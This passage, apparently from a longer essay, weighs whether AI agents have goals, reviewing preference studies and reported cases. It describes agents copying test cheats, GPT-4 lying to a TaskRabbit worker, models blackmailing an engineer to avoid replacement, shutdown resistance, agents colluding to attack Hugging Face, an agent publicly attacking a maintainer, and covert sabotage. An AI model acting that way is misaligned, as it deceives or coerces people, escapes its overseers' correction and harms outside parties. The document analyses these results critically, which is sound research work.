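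A better objection is that the same behavior can fit narrow or broad descriptions of a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and in each case it would make the same moves in the corridor. The coding agent likewise might want the tests to pass, the program to work, or the user to be pleased. If the tests are good and the user is sensible, its log fits all three goals equally well, so we can't use any formula on the log to tell which one it has.

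An observer can change the situation to help tell possible goals apart. If someone replaces the cheese with bread, a mouse that wants cheese will lose interest, but one that is just hungry won't. If someone gives the coding agent a faulty test, it will run different commands depending on whether its goal is to pass the tests or to make the program work. Finer distinctions will always remain, as they do with people, but many make no practical difference.

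Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways. But their classifiers read raw parameters, whereas the probes for the Othello board and the maze read activations, so the result is weak evidence against those probes.

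They recommend that researchers put agents into realistic simulations with other agents and observe how they behave, without first deciding what their goals are. This is good advice, partly because the calculations behind these measures quickly become unmanageable when several agents react to one another. But saying that goal-directedness is "in the eye of the beholder" seems to go too far, because the observer chooses which goal to propose but doesn't determine how well that goal predicts what the system does.

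### Asking models what they prefer

One way to find candidate goals is to ask the model. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and required them to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers then tried to fit a single scale of value, called a utility function, to each model's choices. Because a model does not always answer the same way, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and modelled the probability that the model prefers x to y as

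P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by exactly as much as the combined spread in the denominator, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The choices of larger models fitted such a scale better. Incoherent preferences can form cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted scales also contained values that developers probably didn't intend. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have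 already emerged in language models.

Models often choose whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. Pooling cancels out this bias but can also hide it, because a model that always answers "A" will appear indifferent between the two outcomes, when it may not be evaluating them at all.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, replied that fitting a scale to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that the real test is whether the scale predicts new ones. For example, if a model prefers a cleaner river to a new park, it should also prefer an even cleaner river to the same park. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. A set of seven comparisons with the same outcome passed if a more attractive version never won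 less often than a less attractive one.

With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 54%. With reasoning on, they passed 59% and 74%. Reasoning helped, but size did not help consistently, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had found. The test is so strict that a fall from 50% to 48% at a single step is enough to fail it, so these results do not mean the models choose at random. But they do suggest the models' preferences are less orderly than the small number of cycles implied.

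*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several rankings together predicted models' choices better than one. A model might, for example, apply one ranking when a comparison looks like a moral question and another when it looks like a question about money. If the inconsistencies were only noise around one scale, a model that picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time should pick x over z at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for any single ranking with random noise to explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same.

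Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar problem with amounts of money. If a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, the person should pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers were not consistent with each other, and no single utility function could reproduce them. However, Ford and colleagues asked the models to judge what a person would pay, so the result is only indirect evidence about any preferences the models have themselves.

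Models seem to work no harder for outcomes they say they prefer, so even orderly stated preferences may have little to do with what a model works towards. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this in seven newer models. Utilities fitted to each model's choices predicted 94% of its further choices. The models then wrote entries for a competition whose prize was funding for an outcome with either a high or a low utility for that model.

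When the prize was an outcome the models preferred, their entries won 51% of the time, no better than chance. When a prompt urged them to try hard, their entries won 77% of the time. The models did worse work when the prize was harmful, so the prize does affect what they write.

The result doesn't show that the models want nothing, since a professional translator wouldn't necessarily translate better for a client who supports a good cause. But it does show that a model's choice between "A" and "B" is poor evidence of what it will work for. The figure of ten American lives may be evidence of how GPT-4o answers questions about lives, but not of any aim it would pursue as an agent.

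### One agent or many

In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that an agent's identity can be unstable, as well as its preferences. We can say that an agent kept a goal only if we can say that it was the same agent before and after. They think this is hard to establish for agents built on language models, because the models keep no record of their own, draw their output at random and are sensitive to wording. The models also receive everything as text, so a misleading description of the world can change what an agent does as much as a real change can.

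They think adding memory does not solve this, because stored notes are just more text for the model to read. Two agents could also share a model and some of their notes, which would make it unclear whether they are two agents or one.

People also vary and have unreliable memories, but Perrier and Bennett argue that a person remains the same person however anyone describes them, whereas a new description in the prompt can turn a language model agent into a different one. They accept that how much this matters in practice is largely an empirical question, and they want developers to measure how stable an agent's identity is before and after deploying it.

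Random output seems the least serious of these features. A coding agent that fixes the same bug in three different ways on three runs is still working towards the same result, which is roughly what we expect of something with a goal. Sensitivity to wording is more serious if it changes the result the agent works towards. The lack of a lasting record matters most for goals meant to last for months, because these depend entirely on which notes the software keeps.

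### How one accepted cheat changed the rest

If an agent's goals depend on the text it reads, other agents should be able to change them by writing some of that text. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests was faulty, and every correct program failed it. The instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task, and forbade writing code aimed at particular tests. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

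Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a file with the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, which the software had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Both groups had the same parameters and the same rule against cheating.

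Making the tests pass and writing a correct program within the rules are goals that usually go together, but the faulty test separates them. When working alone, nearly all the agents behaved as if they put the rules first, but after one example nearly all behaved as if they put passing the tests first. A sceptic can say that the agents never had a goal and just continued whatever pattern the record contained. Language models do readily adopt a solution that appears in their prompt.

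Simple copying does not explain all the results, though. Agents that saw exactly the same code cheated at very different rates depending on the mark next to the cheat. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated with no example to copy when they were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated when the record was empty and they were not told this.

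These results fit a steadier goal, such as submitting whatever the system will accept, but that goal alone would not explain why many agents also copied cheats that the system rejected. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works both as permission and as a demonstration of a method, and both effects seem necessary to explain the results.

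The change lasted about as long as the conversation stayed in the agent's context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32%. These results fit the suggestion that the goal belongs to the running agent together with its transcript. They also fit Perrier and Bennett's worry about how easily such an agent turns into a different one.

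Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were of one kind. The spread also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but in networks that worked on a different problem, no agents cheated. Cheating has also spread without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent in a group proving theorems found a way to make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform stored every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents came across the false ones while looking for good techniques.

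Vaid notes that people also break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it, and we don't conclude from this that people have no goals. Not every model gave way under this kind of pressure. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat accepted. But Vaid also cites another team's finding that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

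## Incidents described as AI acting on its own

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of those experiments, so we know what the agents added to it. It is harder to know what the AI contributed in the incidents that newspapers and television have presented as AI acting on its own, because people who retell them tend to leave out the prompt. A system that did something alarming may have had a drive of its own, such as a wish to survive. But it may also have been pursuing a goal or score that people gave it, playing a role the situation suggested, or misreading its instructions.

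### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In autumn 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari said on the television show *Morning Joe* that OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4 could solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. In his account, GPT-4 could not, so it went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, and asked a worker to solve one. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Harari concluded that GPT-4 was already "able to manipulate people". He repeated the story on *The Daily Show* and in *The New York Times*. The science writer Amanda Gefter quotes him in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) and calls the story "wildly misleading".

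ARC Evals ran the test before GPT-4's release in 2023 and later published most of the transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*. The researchers wrote in the prompt that the model could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use a paid service called 2Captcha, and that its task was to hire a human to open an account there. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, the fake name Mary Brown and a debit card with a $250 balance. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and typed back what appeared on the screen.

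GPT-4 wrote a job description and offered $20, and a worker opened the account. The model encountered another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It wrote that it could delegate the puzzle to another instance of itself, which would have been no better at interpreting images. The researcher replaced this with the reasoning that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. People had therefore twice given the model the idea of turning to a human, first in the prompt and then during the run.

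The model wrote the lie itself. After solving one puzzle, the worker jokingly asked whether "Mary" was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The published transcript contains no instruction to lie, although the researchers withheld the exact wording of part of the prompt. The worker solved the second puzzle, but the CAPTCHA had expired by then, so the model never got past it.

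Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* reported in 2023 that the model deceived a person "to get what it wanted done". An interpretationist could accept that wording, but the researchers had chosen the goal. Hiding that it was a machine was a sensible way to finish the assigned task, since the worker might otherwise have stopped. A model playing a character called Mary Brown would also have hidden it. One run can't show which explanation is right, and neither requires the model to have a drive of its own. ARC Evals explains that its staff helped the model past small obstacles to explore abilities just beyond those of current systems. That is a reasonable way to find out what a model may soon be able to do, but it reveals little about how the model behaves without help.

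### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic reported a more alarming result when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its researchers invented a company, gave the model a business goal and let it read and send email. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Anthropic's description of the emails, which implied that an engineer who was having an affair was about to take the model offline and replace it. The set-up also discouraged the model from raising its replacement with other staff. Claude often wrote to the engineer threatening to reveal the affair unless the replacement was called off.

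Anthropic then tried the scenario on 16 models from several companies. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a deliberately extreme version, models could kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert.

Unlike the TaskRabbit transcript, these rates show that the behaviour recurred, but they don't show why. Models from five companies may have done the same thing because they all want to survive, or because they all learned from similar text and were given a story with a predictable continuation. Replacement would also have ended a model's work on its assigned goal, so a threat could have served that goal as well as survival.

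*Teaching Claude Why*, a later paper by Anthropic researchers (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), considers three possible causes: safety training accidentally encouraged the behaviour, other training did, or safety training left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers think the third is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, so the model had little practice at behaving well as an agent. On their account, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it by acting as AI systems in such stories usually do.

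In a related scenario, in which the model could sabotage cancer research, researchers changed the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under a name other than Claude, although the rate was still high under its own name. A survival drive that belonged to the network should not depend on a name. We would expect this difference if safety training had mostly shaped one character, called Claude.

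They also trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, with an emphasis on such stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result is weaker evidence about the original cause, because a remedy can work without reversing what caused the problem, as aspirin does for headaches.

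The Jerusalem Post reports that models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that a situation was real and not a test. This seems to count against role play, because we would expect the reverse if the models were playing along with an obvious fiction. However, the researchers did not control what the models believed, so the runs in which a model decided that the scenario was real may have differed in other ways, such as how much it had reasoned about the engineer.

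Even if the blackmailer was only a character, such a character can do real harm if it can send email or publish articles. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains the plotting library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published an article attacking him personally to make him reverse the decision.

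A low blackmail rate is also hard to interpret, because it mostly measures how a model behaves in blackmail scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values lowered it to about 3%. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios of this kind, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike those in its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

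### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, set up a simpler test. A model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script to shut the machine down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it interfered with the script and carried on with the problems.

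The philosopher David Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that, of 13 models, the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. He finds this unsurprising because the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and given them no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt the work. When the researchers added a request to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when they clarified that the request applied even if shutdown interfered with the task, but in only 2% when they wrote that it took priority over "literally any other instruction".

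A Google DeepMind team then built its own version of the test, described in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, and ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter measure, counting anything other than immediately running the command as a failure, even looking round the folder first. Gemini complied in 7% of runs when it had no advance warning and in 84% when the user's message had asked it to accept a shutdown. When the team made clear that this request overrode all others and that the model should comply by running the command again, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs.

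It also complied in all 1,000 runs when the message added that Gemini itself would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Given the same instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. In another variant, the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models always complied. This seems the strongest evidence against a drive to survive, because a system that valued staying in operation would still value it after finishing the maths problems. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the team accepts that the models may have a mild preference for survival that this test is too noisy to detect.

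The team's explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous, seems only partly right. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated the original test on o4-mini with a prompt that asked it to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". That wording covers the case that arose, and most people would understand it. The model still resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with the 23% Palisade had found under the same conditions. With DeepMind's wording, the rate in the replication fell to zero.

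Gemini's written reasoning suggests two further reasons why it didn't stop. Whenever it failed to comply after a warning, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these cases, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, which was reasonable because maths puzzles often contain tricks. A model that gives a lot of weight to finishing, and treats the shutdown message as a possible trick, needs a very firm instruction before it will stop.

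Palisade's researchers largely accept this. They reply that they never attributed the behaviour to a general wish to survive, and they agree that the models were mainly trying to complete the task. In a later summary, Palisade wrote that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. But the researchers also point out that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes a particular behaviour, just as they can find one that produces it. How hard people searched therefore matters, and Palisade says it came across shutdown resistance on roughly its second attempt. In February 2026 Palisade reported a version with a robot, in which explicit instructions reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

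People still disagree about what task-driven resistance implies. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that instrumental convergence predicts it. In the commenter's view, the model resisted because shutdown would have stopped it from reaching a goal, and its response to a firm instruction showed only that it gave higher priority to following instructions. One of the investigators replied that a model may avoid shutdown because it infers that shutdown would disrupt its current task, or because training has given it a general tendency to protect itself. He thought the first explanation was enough to account for everything in the test.

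The commenter suggested that the general tendency may just be the narrow reasoning applied to more tasks. This seems fair, but the experiment doesn't show how widely models apply that reasoning. Thorstad adds that the test involved one kind of task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the trouble after clear requests came from one of the 13 models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a test of hacking skill that was not designed to see whether AI would misbehave. They were supposed to work separately, but they began to cooperate after one of them judged that it could not solve its task legitimately. They spent days trying to get passing scores by cheating, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The reason they gave most often was to learn how the scoring worked, according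 to Ryan Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The outside investigators, who included Greenblatt of Redwood Research, found that the agents soon knew how to get the right answers without doing the work, but mistakenly believed that the scorer would reject an answer if it detected that they had cheated. That belief would give a system that wanted a passing score, and not just the answers, a reason to find out more about the scorer. Interpretationists look for explanations of this kind.

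Confusion over instructions explains much less here than in the shutdown tests, because the agents knew they were cheating, even though they were wrong about the scorer. A wish to survive also fits their behavior poorly, since some agents ended their own runs early to get information for the others.

Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, considers those early endings very significant. She found large teams working on projects that outlasted any single agent, and members who helped their peers when it did nothing for their own task. She had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately to look for answers. She describes the agents as wanting to make the whole group more capable. She thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier, in which single agents tampered with tests, to an AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company.

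Archer and Suhendra draw almost the opposite conclusion from both this incident and the blackmail experiment. They think the idea of a rogue AI is contradictory, because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to overpower everyone but unable to notice that it was carrying out a command in an absurd way. A chess engine never notices that a game is pointless, but it operates in a closed world of legal positions. They conclude that the agents at Hugging Face had run into the limits of their generality, because a generally intelligent agent would have to question its plan, which plot extenders cannot do.

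The cheating doesn't show that the agents were unable to question their task. A cheated score defeats the purpose of a test, but people who cheat in exams have usually thought about that purpose and want the grade anyway. Some of the agents' behaviour even suggests that they could question their task, since the first agent stopped and judged that its task had no legitimate solution. Archer and Suhendra might answer that it questioned the means and never the aim of passing. This describes the incident well, but it describes a system with a fixed goal, which is what most people who fear rogue AI have in mind.

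A plainer reading is that training had made these agents persistent. The investigators call the main model a "highly-persistent internal model" and attribute only about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing tasks, and in hard tasks the successful attempts are often those that continued after many failures. OpenAI has also said that agents were communicating without permission during training from May onwards. If this ever helped them score higher, training may have strengthened it. The label "highly persistent" doesn't confirm this reading, though, because it only describes how the model behaved.

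The simplest version of this reading makes it hard to explain why some agents gave up their own runs, since an agent that cared only about its own score would have kept going. They may have expected to fail anyway. They were also reading a stream of requests from other agents, often with strong pressure to help, and Vaid's agents adopted a teammate's methods after seeing one example. A language model given a record of devoted teamwork may well continue it by acting as a devoted teammate. One agent passed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget, which makes sense if its goal was to get the task done, no matter which agent finished it.

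Cotra's reading and the plain one are partly compatible. Persistence training would explain where the agents' aims came from, and Cotra is describing what the aims were. A person whose ambition comes from their upbringing is still ambitious. The readings differ on whether such agents would keep cooperating with no score to gain. They should stop if they only wanted passing scores, but continue if they had come to value the group's strength for its own sake. Neither the incident nor the published investigation tests this.

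The agents' goals were narrower than Cotra's comparison with a takeover may suggest. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and that they aimed their efforts at the automatic scorer. This is somewhat reassuring about their goals, but their actions still affected Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

### The comparison with ape language

A year before the incident, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They want better evidence for the risk because they take it seriously.

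In early research on ape language, Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught 132 signs to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who famously signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Koko, a gorilla, learned more than 1,000 signs. Herbert Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would interpret for wild chimpanzees. But when he recorded every session and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's longest utterance, of 16 signs, repeatedly asked for an orange, with little or no grammar. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published these findings.

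Summerfield and colleagues blame the failure on hype, researchers who badly wanted a positive result, reliance on anecdotes without controls, and the lack of a theory of what would count as language. They see similar habits in work on scheming. In one well-known experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that "nothing else matters", then reported that it took unethical steps to do so. They also object to phrases such as "models understand that they are scheming", which build the conclusion into the description.

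The TaskRabbit story closely fits the comparison with Nim. It is one anecdote, and the researcher who replaced the model's reasoning did openly what Nim's trainers did by accident. The blackmail experiment had many runs and later gained some useful variations, but its scenario was chosen partly for its effect on an audience. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". That doesn't make the measured rates of blackmail wrong, but it means we can't use them to estimate how common such behaviour is.

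Methods have improved since. In one of their 2026 scenarios, Lynch and colleagues gave 12 models the chance to interfere with an experiment they might object to, and ran each model 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered in one. The other ten models never did so in a combined 200 runs. They also found that Gemini sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote that the situation might be a test, and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and they warn against using the figures to rank models.

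The criticism about prompting hardly applies to the Hugging Face incident. No researcher suggested or hoped for the attack, and OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, and Cotra has said their findings were much worse than she expected.

The incident is also better documented than a typical anecdote, since the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, but it is still a single event, mostly involving one model on one test. The 700 agents that joined the attack were reading one another's messages, so they are not 700 independent pieces of evidence. One persuasive early message might have led hundreds of them to join. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the investigators used AI agents to help with the analysis, and those agents repeatedly left out evidence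 and were overconfident. Some of the main findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

The lack of controls remains a serious problem. Researchers would have to give the same test to a similar model without persistence training to find out whether that training was responsible. They would also have to run the agents with and without contact to find out how much the agents influenced one another. Vaid's experiments make a similar comparison for contact, with a smaller task and another model, and the results support the view that cheating spreads by example. Nobody has published such a comparison for persistence training.

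It is less clear how to interpret the investigators' mental vocabulary. They wrote of agents' reasons, sacrifices and altruism, largely based on what the agents had written in their own reasoning. Such text can mislead. In experiments that Summerfield and colleagues describe, models used a hint to answer a question but mentioned the hint only 20% to 30% of the time. But the agents at Hugging Face also wrote plans that other agents read and carried out. If we can predict from a plan what dozens of agents will do next, the plan functions much like an intention, though it may lack other features of one. Calling an agent altruistic is a stronger claim, because an agent can end its run in response to a request without caring what happens to anyone.

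Terrace's explanation of Nim is a useful model for a sceptic. He proposed that Nim had no grasp of grammar and produced signs until he got a treat. This was a strong objection to the claim that Nim had language, but it assumed that Nim wanted the treat. Similarly, the agents may have tried whatever had some chance of producing a passing score, with no loyalty to one another and no larger ambition. That explanation gives good reason to doubt that the agents were altruistic, but it still assumes they had a goal.

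## What hands-on use shows about the limits of current systems

Most people who work with AI agents see them fix a bug in a minute and then make up a setting that doesn't exist, or stop halfway through a plan, but never see one attack another company. Someone who deals with made-up settings and abandoned plans every day may find it hard to believe that the system has goals. But many of these failures show only that the system lacks some skill, and a system can have goals without being good at achieving them.

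### What daily users report

Agents have turned much of programming into supervision. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) describes a study by Annie Vella of how 158 professional software engineers use AI, which found that their work had shifted from creating things towards directing the AI and evaluating and correcting its output. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) reports that supervising agents leaves Willison mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. It also cites SWE-chat, a collection of logs from open-source developers who agreed to share their sessions with coding agents. Only 44% of the code the agents produced survived into the versions the developers saved. Some of the discarded code may have been useful experiments, and developers who volunteer their logs may not be typical.

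Agents also lose track of long tasks. *GenAI-based development platform* (2026), a programmer's account of building such tools, reports that an agent given a whole plan to carry out would "simply stop partway through". The programmer's solution was to have an ordinary program, rather than the agent, keep track of the plan and call the agent for one piece at a time.

Current systems seem to do worse at work outside programming. In *The Autonomous Middle*, Koh describes giving a coding agent a well-specified task and coming back to working software, but having to return within five minutes to untangle a strategy memo or a market analysis. Koh attributes the difference to the quick feedback code provides. A broken program usually fails when someone runs it, but it may take a year to find out that a strategy is bad.

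Impressions like these can be wrong in either direction. In early 2025 the non-profit METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which of their 246 tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers seemed to be faster with AI, but METR could not measure the gain reliably, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do their tasks without it. The first trial is still a good reason to prefer measurements to users' own accounts, including those of people who are delighted with their agents.

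### How often models guess

Confident errors are fairly easy to measure. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many subjects and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is roughly

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

so it ignores everything the model got right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol one of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October the firm had measured 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

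The 59% is the share of the questions Astra didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining, not the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right (an invented number). At a rate of 59%, it answers 236 of the other 400 wrongly and declines 164, so 28% of its answers are wrong (236 / 836). A model with the same knowledge and a rate of 4% would give 16 wrong answers.

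Models should also do better on everyday questions than on the test, because Artificial Analysis's October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy. That revision also makes it risky to compare these rates with older ones. A low rate doesn't prove that a model can answer many questions correctly, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Astra guesses a lot, but only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly.

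The gap between 59% and 4% suggests that guessing is a habit that training can strengthen or weaken, rather than something every text predictor must do. Guessing matters to anyone who relies on the answers, but it has little to do with whether the model has goals, since a student who guesses on an exam wants to pass as much as one who leaves the question blank.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which describes how difficult a task an agent can complete. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and find the length at which the chance is 50%, as Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. The curve has the form

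P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β controls how steeply the curve falls. At t = h, the chance is one half.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The 27 hours is the time a person would need for the task. A model may take much less, so the figure doesn't show that models worked, or kept to a goal, for that long. It also doesn't show that a model can safely be left alone with a day's work. If β were 1, a model with this horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 7 hours, and 99% of tasks that take about 16 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them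 very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

The estimates are also imprecise at the top of the range. In March 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few very long tasks and had estimated the human time for many of them instead of measuring it. The trend is clearer than any single estimate. In January Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

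Tasks in real work are usually messier than METR's, which have clear instructions and answers that software can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The November update added some tasks that call for judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

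Figures from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A model with a 27-hour horizon should do much better than that on tasks like METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths that models manage at 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with the lengths predicted from their benchmark scores. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Those predictions were extrapolated from another index, so the exact ratios mean little. People also choose what to delegate, and may hand over harder or vaguer work as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Still, it seems clear that a horizon measured on tidy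 tasks greatly overstates what an agent can do with an ordinary assignment.

### The port of Bun

A large, well-documented project from 2026 shows how much the arrangement of the work matters. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and wrote it in the programming language Zig. By 2026 it had 535,496 lines, and many of its crashes came from memory mistakes, such as using memory after the program had released it. The language Rust rejects most such mistakes before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had Claude translate all of Bun into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and had bought Bun, and he used a model that was not yet public.

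Sumner set the goal because he was tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes and wanted to know whether the new model could do work he thought would take three engineers a year. He also decided to translate everything at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old.

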